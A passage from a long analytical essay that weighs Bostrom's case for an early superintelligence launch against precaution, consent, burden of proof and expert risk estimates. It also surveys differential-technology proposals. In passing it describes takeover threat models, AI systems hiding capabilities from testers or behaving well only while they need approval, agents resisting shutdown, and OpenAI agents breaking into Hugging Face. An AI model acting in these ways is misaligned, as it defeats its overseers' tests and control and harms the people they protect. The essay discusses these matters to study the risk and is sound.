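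Bostrom thinks poor people and people in bad health also have reasons to prefer an early launch, since they have less to lose now and more to gain. He argues that people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, and he concludes that such theories favour even faster development than his main models do.

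A possible reply is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. If that were right, the interests of the young would count for more and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age today so often brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people choosing on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

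This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it does not show that they would risk everyone else's. Many have grandchildren whose lives would also be at risk. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out.

The claim that the sick and the poor gain most also assumes that treatment reaches them in time. Bostrom observes that new medicines need long trials and then years to spread around the world, and he uses this to argue that AI short of superintelligence would not lower death rates quickly. In his models, though, death rates fall on the day superintelligence is launched. If its cures also took several years to arrive, a patient with two years to live would bear the full risk of the launch and get nothing from it. The poor might wait even longer. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI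 development might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question aside.

### What depends on very long lives

The 1,400 years do much of the work in these models. Bostrom gives the cutoffs for a gain of only 20 years, but he does not rerun the timing model for that case. His published formulas make it easy to do:

| Result | 1,400 years after success | 60 years after success |
|---|---|---|
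| Cutoff for now or never | 97% | 33% |
| The same, discounting by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Best wait: risk starts at 5%, falls 10% a year | none | none |
| Best wait: risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | 8 months | 10.8 years |
| Best wait: risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | 9.4 years | 19.5 years |
| Best wait: risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | none | 74 years |

With the smaller gain, launching immediately is still worthwhile at a risk of 5%, but at higher risks the case for launching within a few years mostly disappears. If medicine instead doubled the human lifespan to about 150, a gain between these extremes, the average person would have almost 120 years left and the cutoff would be about 66%. That is still very high, so radical life extension could have a large effect even if it fell far short of 1,400 years. The economist Charles Jones, who weighs AI-driven growth against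 extinction, likewise finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure because a superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. But it is conservative only if ageing is curable, and he mostly assumes, with little evidence, that a superintelligence would find rejuvenation therapies. No known law of nature rules them out, but researchers have not yet restored an old person to youth, so the figure is speculation about what a much greater intelligence could do. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that ageing is curable can't use the 97% figure without adjusting it.

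The argument also weakens if people can slow ageing without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, we learn that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people alive today could expect to see it. When forum readers suggested working on longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make it best to wait longer. But he doubted it would come soon, because progress on ageing has been slow and very few people sign up for cryonics. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early.

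A critic can use the same facts to argue for building weaker or narrower AI first. If it could make people live much longer, it would give everyone more of the patience needed to launch superintelligence safely.

### Amodei's hopes and warnings

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known description of what success could be like. Häggström calls it an inspired text and identifies its central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would do the work, and he thought it might arrive as soon as late 2026 or a few years later.

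Amodei hopes for a century of ordinary progress, which would save a great many lives even if nobody ever cured ageing. This hope is more modest than Bostrom's and easier to believe, but it justifies less risk. The 33% cutoff for 20 extra years may fit it better than the 97% cutoff.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei turns to the risks of AI: systems with the wrong goals, misuse, the concentration of power, job losses and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. He discusses ways to reduce each one. He qualifies his earlier optimism about how well things will go, but still insists that the only way is forward.

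Häggström praises Amodei's openness but finds his proposed safeguards only partly reassuring. He is especially unhappy with how Amodei treats the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power. Amodei answers that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned in the laboratory that this theory will fail, he should explain why. This is a fair demand, since surprising results are as good a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as confident predictions of doom.

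Some of the dangers on Amodei's list would leave everyone alive. Bostrom's simplest model would count a dictatorship that cured ageing as a complete success. His general formula can account for such outcomes because it includes the quality of life after the launch. If that life were only a tenth as good as life now, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 71%. If it were worse than death, no risk would be worth taking, and living for 1,400 years would add to the harm. Bostrom tries only cases in which life after the launch is at least as good as before.

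### Future people and other things people care about

Häggström agrees with Bostrom that one has to weigh gains as well as losses. He objects mainly to counting only people alive today. Bostrom states that restriction openly, but Häggström thinks doing so lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion by calling it an exercise, while politicians and company leaders take it as advice. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

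Häggström also thinks the models misrepresent what matters to the people they do count. He says most people want more than a long and pleasant life, and he himself cares about later generations. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the models could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls that paternalism.

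In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied to other critics who had made similar points. One of them, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, wrote that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but considered it one part of a more complicated ethics, worth studying separately before combining it with the rest. He repeated that people care about their parents as well as their children, and conceded that the wish for the world not to end needed the analysis he had set aside. He also noted that most people already live among machines they can't explain, and thought that AI might help by explaining things better.

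Oliver Habryka, another critic, thought that no society should make decisions on this basis. He wrote that an earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. That is an exaggeration, because in Bostrom's simplest model the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 3%, but a 10% chance would have been enough. If people in 1800 had taken such a gamble and lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

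Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to the distant future. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for present citizens, and they leave their debts to later generations. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest terms, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He thought almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone on Earth had become infertile, even if they could all expect to live out happy lives.

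Habryka has the better argument. Bostrom's examples show that people discount the future, but his models depend on the stronger claim that people give future generations no weight at all.

Habryka also complained that Bostrom states his conclusions as if they held without the restriction to existing people. The paper does end by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, in a sentence that omits this restriction. But Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by becoming permanent. One claim is also more cautious in the forum version, where Bostrom writes that an early launch "plausibly" raises people's life expectancy. In the version on his own site, he calls this "clear".

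One forum reader tested how much it matters that Bostrom's timing model leaves out concern for future people. The reader assumed a risk of extinction that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. A purely self-interested person would then wait eight months before launching and could expect about 1,120 more years of life. If people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of all future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait would cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%.

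## The case for weighing the risks first

In Bostrom's models, a large enough potential gain in years of life can justify the risk of a catastrophe. Before adding up the gains, many critics of AI research would ask whether people could ever recover from the catastrophe, how well anyone knows the odds, who agreed to take the risk, and who has to prove that the research is safe. Each question leads to a separate argument, and someone who rejects one can still accept the others.

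### Losses that nobody can make good

Waiting ten years to build advanced AI would delay the cures it makes possible by ten years, but if building it killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again. People who are unsure whether waiting or building is the mistake should therefore prefer to wait, because they could still change course later.

This is true for humanity as a whole but not for each patient. Someone who dies of cancer in the fourth year of the delay never gets the cure. About 62 million people die every year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a delay of six and a half years would lead to about as many deaths as a 5% risk of killing everyone now alive would on average. So if only people now alive count, the losses from delay and catastrophe can be similar in size. The argument is much stronger for someone who also cares about the loss of everyone who would have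 lived later.

Bostrom gave the classic version for such a person in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, should care far more about safety than speed. Stars are burning energy that a future civilisation could use, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses about 100 trillion possible human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses at most about 1% of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the forum reader's example, about ten more years of waiting cut the risk by 13 points. By Bostrom's 2003 reckoning, a cut that large would justify a delay of even 100 million years.

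The case for waiting holds only if future people matter morally and there could be a great many of them. Waiting must also lower the risk, which it won't do if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. And it must not end in some other disaster or a permanent ban. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) uses one of Bostrom's smaller estimates, 10 million billion future people on Earth alone. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an average loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. But Häggström distrusts sums that multiply tiny chances by vast losses, because anyone who took them literally could hardly cross the street. He now considers future generations an "impractical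 detour". He puts the present risk at a double-digit percentage and thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. Setting future generations aside is probably sensible politics, but it gives up the best answer to Bostrom's heart patient, who is weighing only the prospects of people now alive.

### Acting without knowing the odds

Bostrom's calculations need probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked what people should do when they have none they can trust. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he tried to rescue the idea of precaution from a familiar complaint. If being careful means avoiding everything that might lead to disaster, it rules out every option, because doing nothing might lead to disaster too. Gardiner limited the principle to cases in which it is reasonable to compare options only by their worst outcomes and to choose the option whose worst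 outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. He took three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the last one below himself:

1. People do not know how likely the outcomes are, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
2. They care fairly little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The bolder options could end in something they could not accept.
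4. The bad outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and its odds are unclear. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about what happens if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Whether the danger is realistic is more controversial, but it is hard to dismiss as imaginary when many of the people who build these systems publicly say it is real.

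The principle is hard to apply to AI research because many people care a great deal about the possible gains. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country might consider an ordinary lifespan good enough, but somebody old or ill has less reason to. Climate change, one of Gardiner's examples, fits the principle better because people who burn less fuel can still live well.

A defender of AI research can also object that even without advanced AI, humanity might die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If both options could end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin does not favour either.

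A critic can reply that these other dangers already exist, that people can reduce them without superintelligence, and that a pause adds only a few more years of exposure to them. The reply is good, but it depends on a few years of ordinary danger being less likely to kill everyone than a hasty launch, and maximin was supposed to make such comparisons of probability unnecessary. Precaution can still justify a presumption against irreversible steps, but it cannot settle the matter for someone who thinks the other dangers are just as large.

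### Risks people accept and risks others impose

Häggström also argues for restraint because people should be asked before someone else risks their lives, a reason that depends less on the odds. He imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Writing in August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, Häggström observed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake. GPT-5 did not cause such a catastrophe, but people could still object that they were not asked, as could a passenger who survived a jump the driver made without asking.

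He thinks the AI case is worse than the taxi case in every way they differ: nobody knows the odds, far more people could die, and nobody has given permission. But he gives too little attention to the size of the stakes, because the benefits of a powerful AI system could also be worth far more than five minutes.

People judge a risk very differently depending on who chose it. Hardly anyone would stop a climber from taking a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on a mountain, but forcing a stranger to take the same chance would be a crime, whatever the reward. Bostrom's heart patient is like the climber, because the patient agrees to the operation. That comparison would no longer hold if a surgeon operated on a whole town without their consent because many of them had weak hearts, even if the odds were excellent.

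People impose small risks on one another all the time, as every driver does on pedestrians. Most of us accept this because the risk is tiny, nearly everyone gains from roads, elected governments set the rules, and courts can make careless drivers pay for the harm they cause. The gains from frontier AI could also spread widely, but several of the people building it do not think the risk is tiny, and no court could compensate the victims of an extinction.

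Consent forbids far too much if it means that every person must agree, an objection Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everybody a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people, including most of those that have made the world rich. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson would no longer call that informed consent. Patients waiting for a cure could likewise object that nobody asked for their consent to a delay.

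Häggström accepts that the medical idea of informed consent does not fit technology on this scale. He turns instead to collective consent, which an informed public would give in elections where the risk of AI is a central issue. In 2025 he saw neither such elections nor an informed public.

Opinion polls give some idea of how such a vote might go in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the speed is about right, and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A September 2026 poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result shows public consent to the present race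 or demand for a permanent ban.

Americans make up about 4% of the world's people, so even a clear majority of them has no obvious right to gamble with everyone else's lives. Children and future generations cannot vote at all. Majority consent is a workable standard for risks that a society can survive and learn from, because the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision, but nobody could reverse a decision that killed everyone.

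### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Critics of AI research think it should fall on whoever creates the danger. On this view, a company needs strong evidence that its next system will do more good than harm, and its critics do not have to prove the opposite.

Most versions of the rule require a wide margin. Suppose a company calculates that the expected benefits of a system are 1.1 times the expected costs. If it has overestimated the benefits by a tenth, which is easy to do for one's own project, the benefits only equal the costs. With a tenfold margin, the benefits would still exceed the costs after much larger mistakes. But requiring a margin that wide might stop careful developers from doing anything risky and leave the field to careless ones. A more workable rule would require high confidence that the benefits exceed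 the costs, after people with no stake in the company have examined the published evidence.

Häggström doubts that developers' current methods could meet any such standard. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet once millions of people use it. Since a capable system might hide what it can do, testers can trust the results only if they already know that it is not deceiving them. Testers also have to run the system before they can study it, so some of the danger arises before they have any results.

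He adds that a company can't treat each release as a separate small gamble. If every new model carried a 2% risk of ending the world, humanity would more likely than not be gone after 35 releases. This calculation overstates the risk, because most new models differ only slightly from earlier ones and don't each add a fresh 2%. But it shows why a regulator would have to limit the total risk across all releases and companies.

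When Häggström wrote, no release had caused a disaster for a whole society. He thought this was mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to seriously strain the tests. If he was right, that record offers little reassurance about much stronger systems.

The burden-of-proof argument needs a reason to treat holding back as the default. A defender of AI research could say that anyone who wants to block a cure should have to prove that doing so does more good than harm. Critics could answer that a company that builds a dangerous system puts people at risk, whereas one that declines to build it leaves them as they were. That answer is weaker when a government forbids a company to build something that could have saved people. A better answer is that people can usually reverse a decision not to build. The burden-of-proof argument therefore depends largely on the argument from irreversibility.

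### If anyone builds it

Most critics say that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anybody builds it with anything like today's methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
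2. Good behaviour in training does not ensure that a system will want what its makers want once it has more power and more options. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception.
3. Whatever a superintelligence wanted, it could almost always get more of it with more energy and materials, including those that people need to live.
4. In a conflict with humanity, it would win.
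5. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

If they are right, the probability of catastrophe is higher than even the 97% cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model, so a launch would not be justified. The promised cures would not be a reason to go ahead, since nobody would live to receive them.

Critics mostly attack the comparison with evolution. Evolution had no plan and could not inspect its results, while developers can test a system, retrain it thousands of times and use other AI systems to watch it. Today's models also follow instructions most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system with other goals would also behave well as long as it needed its makers' approval.

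Evidence from current systems supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that training can leave systems with unwanted aims, but it is far from showing that such aims would be lethal in almost every superintelligence. Developers also noticed the break-in and could respond, which gives them some of the practice that Yudkowsky and Soares think will come too late. Nobody has good evidence on the most important question here, which is whether practice on weaker systems carries over to much stronger ones.

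Someone can doubt that catastrophe is certain and still agree that the risks come first. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everybody should cause extreme alarm. This argument is far easier to defend than the claim in the book's title.

### How large people think the risk is

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, one of the highest recent estimates from someone with long experience in the field. He says the figure is not meant to be precise. It reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI remain open. He does not expect anyone to settle them before it is too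 late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

Other insiders give lower figures that are still alarming. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

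In 2023, the group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of researchers, questioning people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future advances in AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) analyses the answers from 1,321 of them. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

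*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the AI race, collects several estimates from people who forecast AI for a living or study its dangers. They look wildly inconsistent until one checks what each person was estimating:

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed | 75% |
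| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% |
| Samotsvety Forecasting, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | more than 10% |
| Nanda, 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | at least 10% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |

Several other surveys asked about a broader range of harms. The survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier covered catastrophes in general, such as those caused by cyberattacks or biological weapons. The experts put the risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers work. They put the chance of the most serious risks above 10% even if people took some measures against them, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest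 potential for catastrophe* (2026).

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep the United States in the lead. The survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026. The result is more useful than most polls because it shows that many of the people who care most about the race already consider the risk too high.

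More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). This policy preference is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone might want to slow down over a 1% risk of extinction or over job losses.

The general public seems more worried than the researchers. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The result is good evidence that many people would not knowingly agree to this danger, though it is weak evidence about the danger itself, since most people who answer such a question have no special knowledge of AI.

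### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people estimate. Extinction is only one way of losing control for good, so an estimate that includes disempowerment should be higher, as should one that covers a longer period. The 75% figure also assumes that companies race, whereas the AI Impacts question left respondents to judge how carefully people would act. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* says of its own figures that an estimate that assumes a race should be higher than one that does not.

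Repetition makes the confusion worse. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but a few lines after quoting him, Shendruk describes the claim as one about 2030. Similarly, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worries that people reacting to his warning turn it into a prediction with a date when they repeat it.

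The wording of a question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked about extreme outcomes in several ways, and the share of researchers who gave them at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the objection that asking about extinction encourages people to take the idea seriously.

A survey from University College London avoided that problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Their answers differed greatly from the extinction warnings, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and only 9% saw more risks. They answered in the summer of 2024, before models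 that reason at length appeared and long before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

These results can be reconciled, because asking people what worries them most does not reveal how likely they think the worst outcome is. A researcher may worry most about false information because she thinks it almost certain to cause harm, and also believe there is a small chance of something far worse. In the AI Impacts survey, even among the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

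The average estimate also depends heavily on who answers. People who take jobs in AI safety usually do so because they already think the danger is serious. Those who build frontier models know things that outsiders do not, but they have jobs and shares to protect, and some may enjoy thinking of their work as world-changing. It isn't clear whether these influences raise or lower the average.

Even careful forecasters with no such ties disagree. Kauk notes that specialists' estimates of the risk differ roughly tenfold from those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. That record, on matters such as elections and wars, may not carry over to an unprecedented technology, but the specialists have no track record, because nobody has ever checked a forecast of human extinction against the result.

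People also disagree about how others will respond. Someone may give a high estimate because she thinks nobody could prevent a catastrophe, or because she thinks people could but will not bother. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* warns that if everyone mistakes the second belief for the first, high estimates could discourage the efforts that would prevent a catastrophe.

### What weight the estimates can bear

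Shendruk argues that such figures sound scientific but are not based on data. She is right that nobody has measured the risk. Forecasters base a 10% chance of rain on many past days with similar weather, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Anyone who uses the 10% figure in Bostrom's formulas to calculate the best launch date to the nearest month is claiming to know far more than anybody does.

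Agreement on a number can be misleading as well. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the human researchers. But he points out that the models had probably absorbed published surveys during training, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. People also repeat figures they have heard, so several researchers answering 10% is much weaker evidence if they have all read the same survey than if they reached the number independently.

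Still, the estimates have some value, and their uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring the risk. If nobody knows the probability, it could be 1% or 50%, and there is no reason to assume it is zero. To dismiss the danger, someone would need a good reason to think that Irving, Hubinger and Nanda are wrong, along with half of the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. Davila Montenegro, who is sceptical of dated predictions, makes the better suggestion that forecasters should set out their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds.

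The arguments in this section depend on the risk estimates in different ways. The rule about the burden of proof requires only a serious risk that developers have not shown to be small, and the estimates are good enough to establish that. Disagreement among the estimates even strengthens the case for using Gardiner's principle, which applies when people cannot trust the odds. The argument from irreversibility depends on how much the risk would fall if people went more slowly, which a single figure cannot show.

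Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought a global AI catastrophe was about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Forecasters who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree on this ratio, and it bears directly on the choice governments and companies face about how fast to proceed. But some of the difference may only reflect timing, because faster progress brings dangerous systems within the forecast period. If slow progress only postponed the same catastrophe, it would give people more years of life without making the eventual launch of those systems any safer.

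## The case for pursuing useful applications and restraining harmful ones

Slowing research would delay the same AI systems by a few years, but people can also choose to build different systems. Medicine needs help designing drugs and running trials, and it is far from obvious that this help must come from a system that can also hack websites or run a company. If much safer kinds of AI could produce most of the hoped-for cures, governments could encourage those kinds and hold back the rest.

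This position assumes that people can tell beforehand, at least roughly, which projects are dangerous, and that someone has the power to direct research. It also assumes that useful abilities can exist without dangerous ones, which the mathematician John von Neumann doubted in the 1950s.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", his name for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, since no ban could bind every country and company. But governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and therefore which arrives first. In biology, for example, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral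 drugs and sensors, and as long a delay as possible for biological weapons.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if all of them are eventually developed. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. In that order, the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas might have killed far fewer people.

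Sandberg also helped to turn Bostrom's suggestion into a fuller proposal. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, would delay or halt risk-increasing technologies, such as methods of making a virus spread more easily. They would give priority to three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Alignment research has this aim for AI.
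- Defensive technologies protect people without changing the dangerous technology. Software that repairs security flaws before an AI system can exploit them is an example.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less danger, as solar panels do. AlphaFold is a substitute if the alternative is a general system that predicts proteins among many other things.

They first proposed this as a principle, then more modestly as one lens that may help people think of policies. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), no longer uses Bostrom's term.

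Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology has a simple, direct effect, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and hard to predict. For example, Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, partly because it could help people defend themselves against tiny self-replicating machines. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) suspects few people would include it now, and wonders how far such lists reflect the worries of their time.

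One big advantage of speeding up protective technology over stopping dangerous technology is that fewer people have to make the right decision. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a harmful technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Suppose instead that ten funders independently consider a useful vaccine, and each has a 60% chance of wrongly turning it down. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. Sandberg draws this contrast and puts more hope in acceleration than in bans. He finds that bans work best when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology and a single authority decides. Frontier AI does need large, visible equipment, but many people want it and no single authority controls it.

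### Narrow tools in place of general agents

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems that are strong in one or two of these, such as a highly capable protein predictor that does nothing else or a general assistant that works under constant supervision.

He would ban superintelligence outright, through an international cap on the computing power used to train and run a system. Below the cap, a system strong in all three properties would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built it. Its developers would face strict liability (paying for harm even if they had taken care) and, in some cases, criminal charges. Companies with more limited systems would get a safe harbour from this liability.

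Aguirre expects governments to be able to enforce the cap because so few companies make the equipment. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes the great majority of the chips. Future chips could be designed to run only with a licence that needs frequent renewal, and to allow their location to be checked. A chip that responds to a coded signal within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

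He admits that a cap could become outdated. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate it would fall about a hundredfold in five years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. Since he wrote in March 2025, existing products have also become more like the systems he would restrict. Models that can run engineering projects for days are general, capable and fairly autonomous, so his rules might now force companies to weaken or withdraw systems that people already use.

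### A system that explains the world without acting in it

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. It would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They worry that training an AI agent to reach goals may also teach it to resist being switched off, because staying on helps it reach almost any goal.

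One part of the system would propose theories to explain the data and estimate how probable each is. Another part would use the theories to answer questions. Suppose there is a 70% probability that a compound blocks an enzyme that a virus needs, and a 30% probability that it does not. If the compound blocks the enzyme, the virus has a 90% chance of dying out in the test tube. Otherwise, it has a 20% chance. The system would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Researchers could then ask which experiment would best tell the two theories apart, and run it themselves.

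Bengio and colleagues would also use the system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. They oppose building superintelligent agents until someone knows how to make them safe by design.

The main weakness is how easily someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask what to do next to reach a goal, do it, report the result and ask again, and a short program could repeat those steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for security measures and laws to prevent it. The design is also still a research plan. Its strongest guarantee, that the answers will approach the correct probabilities, holds only in the limit as computing power grows.

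### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was the first to set out "defensive acceleration", according to *Beyond Defensive Technology*. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he argued that people should build technology faster where it helps them protect themselves. His examples included cleaner indoor air to protect against disease, software that is secure against hackers, and tools that help readers spot false claims. He preferred defences that people can use without depending on a powerful state or company, because whoever ran a central system could turn it against them.

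At first he proposed few restrictions. In a January 2025 follow-up, he supported legal liability for harm from AI. In case liability proved too weak, he also wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

Some defences help attackers too. Nielsen's best example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, because a country that no longer feared retaliation might be more willing to strike first. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post, gives the more everyday example of a large car, which protects its own passengers but shifts the danger to people in smaller cars. One possible answer is to design technologies that work only for defence. Vaccines come close, but an aggressor could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.

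### Free research with a veto on its use

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving researchers free to study what they like and giving committees the power to block harmful uses of the results. A university committee might have eight members: three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two people from affected communities and a lawyer. Five votes could stop the university from licensing a system or handing it to a partner. The committee could use this veto only on narrow grounds, such as weapons that act without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of minorities or breaches of the laws of war. It would have 30 days to decide, researchers could appeal, and every veto would come up for review each year.

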